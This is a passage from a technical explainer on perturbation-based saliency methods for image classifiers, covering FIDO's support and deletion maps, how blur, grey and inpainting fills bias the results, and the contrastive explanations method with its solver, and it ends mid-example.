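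Building the map for one image takes about a minute on a single graphics card. Batches of fewer than four masks gave poor maps because the gradient estimates varied too much. Important pixels have a high keep probability in the support map and a low one in the deletion map, so the user has to invert the deletion map before comparing the two.

The probabilities mostly don't measure degrees of importance. If each pixel had its own probability, the average loss would be linear in each probability with the others held fixed, so it would always have a minimum with every probability at 0 or 1. Values in between therefore come mainly from the interpolation at the edges of a region or from an unfinished search. In slides on the method, Chang and colleagues list the soft edges as a limitation and say they would prefer hard ones.

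### The size penalty has to match the mask

The published equations for FIDO mix two conventions. The formula that combines the photograph with the fill uses 1 for a kept pixel, but the size penalties fit a mask in which 1 means replaced. Someone who codes the equations as printed will penalise kept pixels in the deletion question and replaced pixels in the support question. Removing the whole image then makes both parts of the deletion loss low, and keeping the whole image usually does the same for the support loss, so neither loss favours a small region.

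With $s$ for the log-odds of the class and 1 for a kept pixel throughout, the consistent losses are:

$$L_{\text{deletion}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta(z)}\bigl[s(\Phi(x, z)) + \lambda\|1 - z\|_1\bigr]$$

$$L_{\text{support}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta(z)}\bigl[-s(\Phi(x, z)) + \lambda\|z\|_1\bigr]$$

These have the same signs as Fong and Vedaldi's two games. The published maps show small regions, so the experiments presumably used the consistent form. The names are just as easy to confuse. The slides correctly describe the support question as finding the part that keeps the class when the rest is obscured, but label it the smallest deleted region.

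In a simple example, a photograph of a dog has two parts, a head and a body, and the penalty is 1.5 per part. The log-odds of "dog" are 4 with both parts, 3 with only the head, 1 with only the body and −3 with neither.

| Parts kept | Log-odds | Support loss | Deletion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and body | 4 | −4 + 3 = −1 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| Head | 3 | −3 + 1.5 = −1.5 | 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 |
| Body | 1 | −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |
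| Neither | −3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | −3 + 3 = 0 |

The support search keeps only the head, with a loss of −1.5. The deletion search removes both parts, with a loss of 0, because the classifier still assigns a 73% probability of "dog" to a dog's body without a head. If the penalties were reversed, the support search would keep both parts, with a loss of −4.

The example also shows why the search needs enough steps. When both keep probabilities are 0.5, keeping the head lowers the average support loss by 3 and keeping the body lowers it by 1, so both probabilities rise. The body's probability starts to fall only once the head's passes about 0.83. By then the head is usually kept, and keeping the body as well adds only 1 to the score but incurs a penalty of 1.5. If the search stops too early, the map marks the body as important.

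The penalty per pixel matters as much. With a penalty below 1 per part, the answer to the support question would include the body too. Chang and colleagues mostly used $\lambda = 0.001$. If the penalty counts every pixel of the full-size image, a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels has to add roughly 1 to the log-odds to be kept. All the methods they compared produced scattered specks when $\lambda$ was low, so it makes sense to run several values and look for a region that persists across them.

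### Results on ImageNet

Dabkowski and Gal proposed a measure for support regions, the saliency metric. It takes the smallest rectangle that contains all the marked pixels, crops the photograph to that rectangle, enlarges the crop to the classifier's input size and computes

$$\log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p$$

where $a$ is the rectangle's share of the image and $p$ the class probability for the crop. Lower is better. A crop of 20% of the image with a probability of 0.8 scores −1.39. If one stray pixel in a corner stretches the rectangle to 90% of the image, the score rises to 0.12, even if the probability stays the same. The metric therefore punishes scattered artefacts heavily.

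The localisation test compares the rectangle with a box that a person drew around the object. It counts an error unless the area the two share is more than half the area they cover together. Chang and colleagues ran both tests in 2018 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a ResNet:

| Source of the rectangle | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 1.029 | 59.7% |
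| Box in the centre, half the image | 0.414 | 46.9% |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.392 | 0.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.433 | 41.9% |
| Masking network, Dabkowski and Gal | 0.076 | 47.8% |
| FIDO, mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| FIDO, blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| FIDO, average of nearby pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| FIDO, variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| FIDO, CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

FIDO with CA-GAN has the best saliency metric and nearly the worst localisation error, both because it marks small regions. If it marks only a bird's head, a rectangle around the head can't match a box around the whole bird, however well the head supports the prediction. The localisation error of 57% therefore rules FIDO out as a way to find objects, but it isn't evidence that the map is wrong.

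The saliency metric is closer to measuring what the support question is about, but its figures are easy to overrate. A value of −0.021 means that the class probability of the crop is typically about as large as the crop's share of the image, for example 0.4 for a crop that covers 40% of it. That is better than the score for boxes drawn by people, but the classifier must still have been unsure about many of the crops.

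The localisation figures also depend heavily on the set-up. Dabkowski and Gal reported an error of 36.7% for their masking network with ResNet-50, 11 percentage points lower than the figure in the table. Chang and colleagues used a released version of the network, which may differ from the original. They also chose the Grad-CAM threshold that gave the lowest localisation error, but used a fixed threshold of 0.5 for FIDO.

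Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, reran FIDO on 2,000 correctly classified images and tuned the threshold for every method. FIDO's error was then 27.9%, slightly lower than the 29.35% for Fong and Vedaldi's method. But marking the whole image gave an error of about 39% in this set-up, instead of 59.7%, so the figures can't be compared across the two papers.

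Some individual maps are informative. In a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, FIDO marked part of the net around the fish, while Dabkowski and Gal's masking network left that part out. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier uses context. They tested only AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, all from 2015 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published FIDO results for a vision transformer.

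### A test with the same inpainter

In another test, on 763 images that the ResNet classified correctly, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of saliency, starting with the highest, and counted how many it took to lower the class score by a given share. To match the size of the methods' regions, they used a penalty five times higher for the method of Fong and Vedaldi. FIDO with CA-GAN needed the fewest pixels for most shares.

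The test is biased towards FIDO, though, because CA-GAN also supplied the replacement pixels. FIDO had optimised its map for CA-GAN's fills, while the other maps came from searches with blur or random colours. Part of FIDO's lead may therefore come only from using the same inpainter as the test.

Agarwal and Nguyen ran a similar test but replaced the removed pixels with grey. They measured the average class probability during the removal, so lower is better. On ImageNet, FIDO scored 0.164 and Fong and Vedaldi's method 0.165, compared with 0.208 for random maps. FIDO's lead had almost disappeared, and LIME did better than both, with 0.136. This test is biased too, because LIME builds its maps by greying out segments. It also measures deletion, while FIDO's maps were made for the support question. A fairer comparison would use a fill, or preferably several, that none of the methods had used.

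### Is it the inpainter or the search?

FIDO added an inpainter and replaced the continuous mask of Fong and Vedaldi with sampled masks. Chang and colleagues tested these changes separately on 1,000 ImageNet images. To use the inpainter with a continuous mask, they had to choose a threshold below which a pixel counts as missing.

| Search | Fill | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous mask | Blur | 1.097 |
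| Continuous mask | Random colour | 0.912 |
| Continuous mask with a threshold | CA-GAN | 0.535 to 1.426 |
| Sampled masks (FIDO) | Blur | 0.763 |
| Sampled masks (FIDO) | Random colour | 0.784 |
| Sampled masks (FIDO) | CA-GAN | −0.092 |

Starting from a continuous mask with blur, sampling alone improves the metric by 0.33, and the inpainter alone improves it by 0.56 at the best of eight thresholds. Together they improve it by 1.19, more than the sum of the separate gains. Without sampling, the inpainter is unreliable because its score depends heavily on the threshold. The score was 0.535 at a threshold of 0.3, but it was much worse at 0.2 (1.272) and 0.5 (1.103). In preliminary experiments, Agarwal and Nguyen similarly found that adding an inpainter to Fong and Vedaldi's original search didn't make the maps more accurate.

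So an existing mask search needs both a better fill in place of the blur and masks that clearly separate kept pixels from missing ones.

### Why deletion maps show more artefacts

Chang and colleagues found more fragments and specks around the object in deletion maps than in support maps, especially with a weak fill such as the mean colour. They suspect this is because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. A random change to the image is much more likely to raise the score of one of the other 999 classes than the score of the class under study.

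The log-odds of a class show how this helps the deletion search. They equal the raw score of the class minus a combined score for all the others:

$$s_c - \log\sum_{j \neq c} e^{s_j}$$

Suppose "dog" has a raw score of 5 and the other classes' scores combine to 2, so the log-odds of "dog" are 3. A few specks in the background then raise the score of "jigsaw puzzle" to 5. The log-odds of "dog" fall to about −0.05, although the dog is intact and its raw score hasn't changed. For the deletion search, this is nearly as good as removing evidence for the dog, and it may take fewer pixels. These specks don't help the support search, which needs a high score for "dog". A user can check a deletion map by looking at the raw score of the original class. If it stays high while another class overtakes it, replacing the region hasn't removed the evidence.

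Agarwal and Nguyen nevertheless prefer the deletion question because it matches inpainters' training. CA-GAN, which they call DeepFill-v1, learned to fill a hole from its surroundings. For the deletion question, it does this by filling the object's place with background. For the support question, it has to generate the surroundings of an object, which it never learned to do. In their tests on photographs of birds, the generated backgrounds contained feathers and beaks copied from the bird.

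A support map may mark too small a region if the inpainter adds evidence for the class. For example, if FIDO keeps a bird's eye and the inpainter paints feathers around it, the classifier may recognise the bird partly from the feathers, and the eye alone may not be sufficient. The saliency metric avoids this problem because it crops the photograph and uses no fill, so FIDO's good score suggests that copied features don't explain the whole result.

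Agarwal and Nguyen also see support for the deletion question in their own method, MP2-G, which starts with the full image and removes more and more of it until the class probability falls to chance. Its localisation error was 24.03%, compared with 27.9% for FIDO. But the same method reached 24.4% with blur instead of an inpainter, so nearly all of its advantage over FIDO remains without inpainting and may well come from the different search. Settling the matter would require using the same search and inpainter for both questions and scoring the results on a large set of images. The side-by-side maps of Chang and colleagues come closest, but they cover only a handful of examples.

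Until then, it is reasonable to start with the support question, as Chang and colleagues do, and to look at the filled images as well as the map. If parts of the object appear in the background, the support region is suspect. The deletion question is the right one when the user wants a counterfactual.

### Checking a map, and using a diffusion inpainter

FIDO outputs a map of probabilities, and no image it gives the classifier corresponds exactly to that map. A user should therefore use a threshold of 0.5 to mark each pixel as kept or removed, fill the removed pixels several times and run the classifier on each result. For a support map, the classifier should still predict the class in nearly all of them. For a deletion map, the user should report the fraction of fills that change the class and list the new classes, because FIDO doesn't specify one. Repeating the search with another random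 seed also helps. Chang and colleagues got similar maps from four seeds, at least in the examples they show.

Chang and colleagues expected FIDO to improve along with generative models, since its explanations can only be as realistic as its fills. Diffusion models are now the usual choice for realistic images, but no one appears to have published a version of FIDO with a diffusion inpainter, or a comparison between FIDO and the diffusion-based counterfactual methods of 2025 and 2026. Much of that newer work aims to produce an edited photograph instead of a saliency map, and uses a mask to confine the edit that turns the object into another class. FIDO's 2018 results therefore show that an inpainter can beat blur in a mask search, but they do not show that FIDO is still competitive.

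Computation is one likely obstacle. With 300 batches of four masks, FIDO needs 1,200 fills per image. CA-GAN makes each fill in one pass, whereas a diffusion model that takes 50 denoising steps per fill would need 60,000 passes. Searching with a fast inpainter and using the diffusion model only for the final check would take less computation. A check with 20 fills would need 1,000 diffusion passes, and it would also avoid the bias of testing a map with the inpainter that produced it.

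## Choosing what fills the removed region

When a method removes part of an image, the classifier responds to the fill as well as to the loss of the original content, and the effect of the fill can be large. In an example from Agarwal and Nguyen, ResNet-50 recognised a freight car in a photograph with a probability of 0.832. A grey patch over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, but greying out segments of the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. The larger drop probably occurred because the network handled a photograph full of grey holes badly, not because the background matters more than the car. A saliency map or a removable region therefore describes the classifier's response to one particular fill.

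### What each fill assumes

| Fill | What it assumes | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed colour (black, grey, dataset mean) | The colour is neutral for the classifier | Flat areas with hard edges look like other classes, such as a jigsaw puzzle |
| Mean colour of each segment | A segment's colour is not evidence | The colours and rough layout of the object remain |
| Random noise | Noise is not evidence for anything | The image resembles nothing in the training data |
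| Blur | Only fine detail matters | Large shapes and colours remain |
| Average of nearby pixels, with some noise | The surroundings continue smoothly into the hole | It can't produce texture or objects, so large holes look smeared |
| GAN inpainter | The surroundings determine what belongs in the hole | It may restore the removed object or copy parts of it |
| Diffusion inpainter | As for a GAN, and the prompt and random seed make little difference | It may insert a new object, and similar fills can give opposite results |

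Agarwal and Nguyen compared four of these fills. They cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole, and counted how often an Inception-v3 network still predicted the right class. The network was right for 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% of those filled with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with noise. In their summary, they write that blurred or greyed-out birds are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but this is true only of blur. The ratio for grey is 1.5, and noise removed more evidence of the bird than inpainting did. The test measures how well a fill hides the bird, but doesn't show whether the fill adds false evidence for another class.

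Blurring a region hides the least from the classifier. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire photographs, the average probability of the original class was still 0.32. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) found that LIME's default fill, the mean colour of each segment, also hides less than a single colour used for all segments. The problem grows with the number of segments, because small segments are already nearly uniform in colour.

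A fill can also leave the outline of the hole visible, and a bird-shaped grey patch still suggests a bird. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that the shape of the removed region leaks information. It proposes noisy linear imputation, which *IBO* (2024), a paper on tissue images, describes as a linear combination of the surrounding pixels with added noise. A network trained to detect filled pixels did much worse with this method than with a fixed colour.

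The choice of fill also affects published comparisons of explanation methods. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) report in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that tests that rank these methods by removing pixels give contradictory rankings, partly because there are many fills to choose from.

### Constant fills push predictions towards certain classes

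In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16 by 16 pixel patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and recorded the predictions of a ResNet-50. As they removed more patches, the predictions gathered in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions had little to do with what was still visible. This happened even when they removed the least salient patches first, so the loss of the object can't explain it. They call the effect missingness bias.

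Other fixed colours and random colours gave much the same result. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and people could still recognise some of the blurred photographs.

The bias also affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight fill colours, and the top segments for any two colours agreed hardly more than random choices would. Blacking out LIME's highest-ranked segments changed the prediction about as quickly as blacking out random ones. The learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi did no better with a black fill. In a removal search like SEDC, a class change may therefore come from the black patches themselves, as a new class such as "crossword puzzle" would suggest.

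With a vision transformer, the user can avoid filling the removed region by deleting its tokens before the first attention layer. This works because each token encodes its patch's position and the attention layers accept any number of tokens. When tokens were dropped this way, the small transformer ViT-S mostly kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and its predictions stayed spread across the classes. Blacking out pixels caused less bias in the transformer than in the ResNet, but more than dropping tokens did.

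Dropping tokens requires changing how the network runs, so it isn't possible with query-only access. If the removed region covers only part of a patch, the whole token must be dropped. The method also can't handle masks with values between 0 and 1, so it can't be used with a continuous mask search like Fong and Vedaldi's.

Retraining the classifier is another option. After Jain and colleagues trained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, LIME's maps did better than random ones. But the retrained network isn't the one the user wanted to explain.

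### What later work found about the bias

Later work suggests that ordinary fills are less safe for transformers than the 2022 results imply. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) show examples in which deleting, blurring or averaging randomly chosen pixels changes the predictions of a ResNet and a ViT, even though most of the content remains visible. The results may differ because altering scattered pixels damages many tokens at once, whereas Jain and colleagues removed whole patches.

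Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in a transformer fine-tuned on brain scans. It correctly predicted "tumor" for one scan, but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and the tumour was still visible. Their measure of the bias compares how often the classifier predicts each class on masked and on intact images:

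$$\text{bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images. If a classifier predicts "healthy" for half the intact scans and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. A harmful fill can still have zero bias, because equal numbers of wrong changes in both directions cancel out.

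Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and adds one linear layer to its output. The layer takes the list of logits $z$ for a masked image and returns $Wz + b$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the prediction for the masked image matches the classifier's prediction for the intact one. In their tests, this often reduced the bias more than retraining or making the transformer ignore the removed patches. Filling the region with the mean colour instead of black gave inconsistent results.

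MCal requires little computation, but its training rewards keeping the original class even when the mask covers the decisive evidence. This is a drawback for counterfactuals, because the corrected classifier might keep the original class where the uncorrected one would change it. A user should therefore confirm any class change on the uncorrected classifier. The correction also needs the logits, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes the full matrix $W$ has a million entries, which makes overfitting likely without further constraints.

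### An inpainter in three attribution methods

In a test first published in 2019 and later revised, Agarwal and Nguyen took three existing methods and changed only the fill. They generated the new fill with DeepFill-v1, the inpainter called CA-GAN in FIDO's experiments. The first method slides a 29 by 29 pixel patch across the image and records how far the class probability falls at each position. The second is LIME, with 1,000 random samples per image. The third, MP2, is their own simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's search. The first two methods normally fill the removed region with grey, and MP2 normally fills it with blur.

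They measured accuracy with three metrics also used in the comparisons with FIDO: the localisation error, the saliency metric and the deletion score (the average class probability in their grey-fill test). To test robustness, they varied one setting per method (the patch size, LIME's random samples, or the resolution of MP2's mask) and compared the resulting maps by structural similarity and pixel rank correlation. Each table cell gives the ImageNet results with the usual fill and then with the inpainter.

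| Method | Localisation error (lower is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) | Structural similarity (higher is better) | Rank correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 39.0% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.40 → 0.32 |
| LIME, 50 segments | 28.1% → 26.6% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.55 → 0.65 | 0.57 → 0.67 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.0% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.52 → 0.70 |

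The deletion score improved for all three methods, and did so again on the scene dataset Places365. LIME's improvement is the most convincing, because this test is biased towards the original LIME. The gains in localisation are small. MP2 gained about seven images out of 2,000, and even with the inpainter the sliding patch did about as well as a box around the whole image. On the saliency metric, the sliding patch and MP2 improved but LIME did not.

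Robustness also mostly improved, especially for LIME with 150 segments, where structural similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.37. The exceptions were MP2's structural similarity, which hardly changed, and the sliding patch's rank correlation, which fell. On photographs of birds and medium-sized objects, the original LIME was often the more robust version.

Agarwal and Nguyen traced LIME's instability to the same bias that Jain and colleagues later measured. The classifier assigned about a fifth of LIME's grey-filled samples to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. A linear model fitted to such samples learns little about the object. The inpainted samples were spread almost evenly over the classes.

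### When the inpainter puts the object back

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) repeated the LIME experiment with a stronger inpainter, LaMa (2022). They call this version LILI and the DeepFill version LIME-G. They chose LaMa over newer diffusion models because LIME needs about 1,000 fills per explanation.

For a photograph of a band-aid, none of eight simple fills made LIME rank the band-aid first, but LILI did. The simple fills included black, the mean colour of the image and the mean colour of neighbouring segments. The gradient also suggests that the band-aid influences the prediction, though nobody knows the correct ranking.

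A stronger inpainter can restore the object that was meant to be removed. In another photograph, Lindl and colleagues removed a segment with three rose hips, and LaMa painted them back because the segmentation had left thin slivers of them just outside the hole. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so LIME would have scored the rose hips as unimportant.

LILI counters this by enlarging the removed region:

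1. Divide the image into segments, as in LIME.
2. Trace the outline of each segment and extend the segment by $m$ pixels in every direction.
3. For each sample, choose at random which segments to remove, and combine their enlarged versions into one hole.
4. Fill the hole with LaMa and query the classifier.
5. Fit LIME's linear model to the results.

With an extension of 8 pixels, the rose hips disappeared and the confidence dropped sharply. But a larger extension also removes more of the neighbouring segments, so their evidence counts towards the wrong segment. In the tests on 100 ImageNet photographs with InceptionV3, 3 pixels gave LILI its best average:

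| Measure | LIME | LIME-G | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real images (FID, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric, no extension (lower is better) | −1.625 | −1.637 | −1.766 |
| Saliency metric, best extension | – | −1.744 (8 pixels) | −1.816 (3 pixels) |
| Agreement between ten runs (1 is complete) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation, no extension | 4.4 | 8.7 | 12.1 |

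The FID compares the features a network computes for real and for filled images, here on a larger set of 10,000 photographs. LILI's low value means its samples look natural, but it doesn't show that LaMa removed anything, because an inpainter that restored every object perfectly would score even better.

LILI beats LIME by 0.19 on the saliency metric. For crops of equal size, this corresponds to a class probability of 0.70 instead of 0.58. LILI beats the best version of LIME-G by only 0.07, which is a small difference for 100 images whose scores vary widely. Lindl and colleagues also chose the best extension using the same images, which biases the results in favor of both inpainting methods.

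The stability results contradict those of Agarwal and Nguyen, who found LIME-G more stable than LIME, but the set-ups differ in several ways. For LIME, Lindl and colleagues used the default fill, the mean colour of each segment, while Agarwal and Nguyen used grey. They also measured stability by the ranking of the top ten segments instead of the similarity of whole maps. Lindl and colleagues suspect that inpainting is less stable because the fill for a segment depends on which other segments are missing. If an object spans two segments, it may disappear only when both are removed. Stability alone is a weak argument for LIME, since its map for the band-aid could be wrong in the same way every time.

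Diffusion inpainters produce more realistic images, but similar problems remain. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used Stable Diffusion to remove seals from 44 drone photographs. Their seal detector then found nothing in 36 of them (82%). When they asked for boats in place of the seals, only 20 of the 44 edits produced a plausible boat, and the detector still classified half of those as seals. In one case, two fills looked almost the same, but the detector found nothing in one and a seal in the other, with a confidence of 0.45, so a single diffusion fill is weak evidence.

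The best inpainter also depends on the images. LaMa did well in LILI, but on the seal photographs it often left unrealistic or incomplete fills, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues preferred Stable Diffusion after looking at the results of four models. Cohen and colleagues, who use Stable Diffusion to evaluate saliency maps, found that it fills scattered single pixels badly. They prompt it with the name of the classifier's second-ranked class. When the hole covers more than half the image, Stable Diffusion often just adds an object of that class.

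### Familiar images or neutral content

Realistic fills keep the image similar to those the classifier was trained on, but the classifier's output then depends on what the inpainter generates, which may be the same thing the user wanted to remove.

Suppose a classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph of a boat on a lake, and would give it 0.10 for open water. The user removes the boat, but the inpainter has learned that lakes often have boats and paints a new one in three out of four fills. The average probability is then 0.70, a drop of only 0.20, so the map shows the boat as fairly unimportant. If every fill showed open water, the drop would be 0.80.

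Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. If boats are that common on lakes, 0.70 is the average over plausible completions, which FIDO is designed to estimate, and the drop of 0.20 is how much the classifier's score would fall if it didn't know what was in the removed region. A counterfactual is about the classifier's output when there is no boat, so only the fills with open water are relevant.

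The inpainter may also share the classifier's biases. If an inpainter were trained on the same photographs as the classifier that relied on a spoon to recognise chocolate sauce, it could paint the spoon back in, and the map would then fail to show that the classifier relied on the spoon. Agarwal and Nguyen did not train their classifier or inpainter, but both had been trained on the same image collection.

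A plain fill is less likely to hide such a flaw, but it can make irrelevant regions look important. When Agarwal and Nguyen slid a large grey patch over areas outside the object, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 for an inpainted patch. Neither kind of fill is reliable by itself, but they tend to fail in different ways, so it makes sense to use both.

### Comparing fills in practice

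1. Choose at least two fills that work differently, such as a fixed colour and an inpainter. For a transformer with internal access, dropping tokens can replace the fixed colour.
2. Test each fill on a few hundred images before explaining any. Remove random patches and count the predicted classes. If a few unrelated classes become much more common, the fill is biased.
3. Run the explanation method once with each fill, keeping the segmentation and all other settings the same. Repeat one of the runs with another random seed, to see how much the maps differ without a change of fill.
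4. Look at the filled images. If the object is still there or has come back, enlarge the hole by 3 to 8 pixels and try again. If the inpainter has added a new object, draw several fills and report the results with and without it separately.
5. Fill each region that a search returns with the other fills as well, and record the predicted class each time.
6. As a control, apply each fill to a background region of the same size. A large drop there means that the fill itself affects the classifier.

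If filling a region with a fixed colour marks it as important and inpainting doesn't, the filled images usually help to explain why. If the inpainter has redrawn the object, its map is wrong for a counterfactual. If the object is gone and filling the control region with the fixed colour also lowers the score, the fixed colour is more likely to be at fault. If only the inpainter marks the region as important, it may have painted in evidence for another class, or the fixed colour may be too similar to the original, as grey is on a grey seal.

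If the cause stays unclear, the user should publish both maps, outline the regions where they disagree, and name the fill in the caption, as in "Blurring the beak changes the class to cormorant, but inpainting it changes the class in only 6 of 20 fills."

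## Finding what is present and what is absent under an autoencoder penalty

The contrastive explanations method of Dhurandhar and colleagues assumes that some pixel value, such as the black background of a handwritten digit, means that nothing is there. Moving a pixel away from this value adds something to the image, and moving it back removes something, so the method doesn't need an inpainter. An autoencoder can help keep the results realistic, but it only scores images and doesn't fill in missing regions.

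The method returns a pertinent positive, which is enough by itself to keep the predicted class, and a pertinent negative, which would change the class if added. In the flu example of Dhurandhar and colleagues, the pertinent positives would fit pneumonia just as well, and only the missing symptoms distinguish the two. The pertinent positive that the method computes has to meet a stricter requirement, because the classifier must predict the original class from it alone.

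A pertinent negative is something missing from the image whose absence supports the prediction. This also distinguishes it from the negative regions on some saliency maps, which are in the image and count against the predicted class.

### The two objectives

For a query image $x$ with predicted class $t$, the pertinent negative is the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\, f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|x+\delta-\text{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

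where $\delta$ may only add to the image, and AE stands for the autoencoder's reconstruction. The first term contains a hinge loss, so called because it stops falling at a certain point:

$$f^{\text{neg}}_\kappa(x,\delta) = \max\bigl\{s_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq t} s_i(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\bigr\}$$

The loss is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. If the original class "3" scores 8 and the next highest class, "5", scores 6, the loss is 2. With a margin $\kappa$ of 0, the loss stops falling once the two scores are equal. With a margin of 5, it keeps falling until the other class's score is 5 higher.

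The next two terms, together called the elastic net, are the sum of the absolute changes, weighted by $\beta$, and the sum of the squared changes. They keep the result near the query image. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, is the reconstruction error of the changed image. It keeps the result near realistic images, whether or not they resemble the query. If the query is a 3, the last term discourages adding a faint haze, which is unrealistic even though it changes the image little. The elastic net discourages replacing the 3 with a clean 5 in someone else's handwriting, which is realistic but far from the query.

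The objective for the pertinent positive looks almost the same:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\, f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x,\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2 + \gamma\,\|\delta-\text{AE}(\delta)\|_2^2$$

$$f^{\text{pos}}_\kappa(x,\delta) = \max\bigl\{\max_{i\neq t} s_i(\delta) - s_t(\delta),\ -\kappa\bigr\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the part of the image that remains, and it is the classifier's only input. The elastic net therefore measures how much is left, and pulls the result towards the blank image instead of the query. Dhurandhar and colleagues call the pertinent positive "necessary and sufficient", but the objective tests only whether it is sufficient, so either of the two identical dogs in the earlier example would pass.

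Allowing only additions doesn't rule out changes that nobody can see, because a haze is also an addition. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (Kenny and Keane, 2020) gives an example of an invisible change, a minimal edit that made a network correctly classify an 8 it had misclassified. The $\beta$ term, which discourages many tiny changes, and the autoencoder have to prevent such changes.

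The reconstruction error is only a stand-in for realism. *Gradient-based Counterfactual Explanations using Tractable Probabilistic Models* (2022) points out that this error doesn't give the probability of an image, which can't be computed directly in this set-up. The error also doesn't depend on which class the image is supposed to resemble.

### How the solver works

The solver is a version of FISTA, an algorithm for objectives that contain a sum of absolute values. For a pertinent negative, it works like this:

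1. Start with no change and with $c = 0.1$.
2. Compute the gradient of all terms except the absolute changes, and take a step against it. The step size starts at 0.01 and decreases.
3. Shrink every entry of the change towards zero by $\beta$, and set entries smaller than $\beta$ to zero.
4. Project the result onto the allowed changes by setting every negative entry to zero.
5. Move a little further in the direction of the last change, to speed up the search, and project again.
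6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 1,000 iterations. Among all the changes that flipped the class, keep the one with the smallest elastic net.
7. Adjust $c$ and start again, for nine rounds in total. Return the best change from any round.

Suppose an image has three blank pixels, and the gradient step would change them by (0.35, 0.06, −0.20). With $\beta = 0.1$, shrinking gives (0.25, 0, −0.10), which eliminates the small change to the second pixel. The projection then sets the negative entry to zero, because a blank pixel can't be dimmed, and leaves (0.25, 0, 0). For a pertinent positive, the projection instead keeps each pixel between blank and its original value, so the search can only keep or dim what is already there.

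If no iteration in a round flips the class, $c$ rises tenfold. If one does, the next round uses a smaller $c$, which gives more weight to the size of the change and its realism. In an open-source implementation, Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, the next value is the midpoint between the highest $c$ that failed and the lowest that worked. If 0.1 and 1 fail and 10 works, the next round tries 5.5. Nine rounds take 9,000 gradient steps, each of which runs the classifier (and the autoencoder, if there is one) forwards and backwards. Finding the pertinent positive takes another 9,000 steps.

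Step 3 differs from the standard algorithm, which would shrink each entry by $\beta$ times the step size, or 0.001 at the start. The published update and Seldon's code both shrink it by $\beta$ itself, which is 0.1. The search therefore behaves as if $\beta$ were 10 at first, and even larger as the step size decreases. At the start, a pixel can leave zero only if its gradient exceeds 10, so with a low $c$ the search may not change any pixels. Someone who copies $\beta = 0.1$ into a standard solver will get changes spread over many more pixels.

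Step 6 also has a weakness. It ranks the candidates by the elastic net alone, so the autoencoder influences which images the search passes through but not which of them it returns. A user who cares about realism can save all the candidates that flipped the class and add the reconstruction error to the ranking.

### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two blank pixels, the search can add brightness $d_1$ and $d_2$ to them, and the class flips once $4d_1 + d_2 = 2$. The first pixel then has four times as much effect as the second. Without an autoencoder, the cheapest change that flips the class depends on $\beta$:

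| $\beta$ | Change to the first pixel | Change to the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.471 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 0.479 | 0.082 |
| 1/3 or more | 0.5 | 0 |

At $\beta = 0$, the penalty counts only the squares, so a small change to the second pixel adds almost nothing to it and the search uses both pixels. The $\beta$ term penalizes even the smallest change. Starting from (0.5, 0), adding a small amount $e$ to the second pixel raises the penalty by $\beta e$ and allows the first pixel to drop by $e/4$, which lowers the penalty by $(1+\beta)e/4$. The decrease is larger than the increase only when $\beta$ is below 1/3.

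Now suppose an autoencoder has only ever seen strokes two pixels wide, so it reconstructs both pixels as their average. Its error is $(d_1-d_2)^2/2$, which is zero only for equal pairs. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cheapest change becomes:

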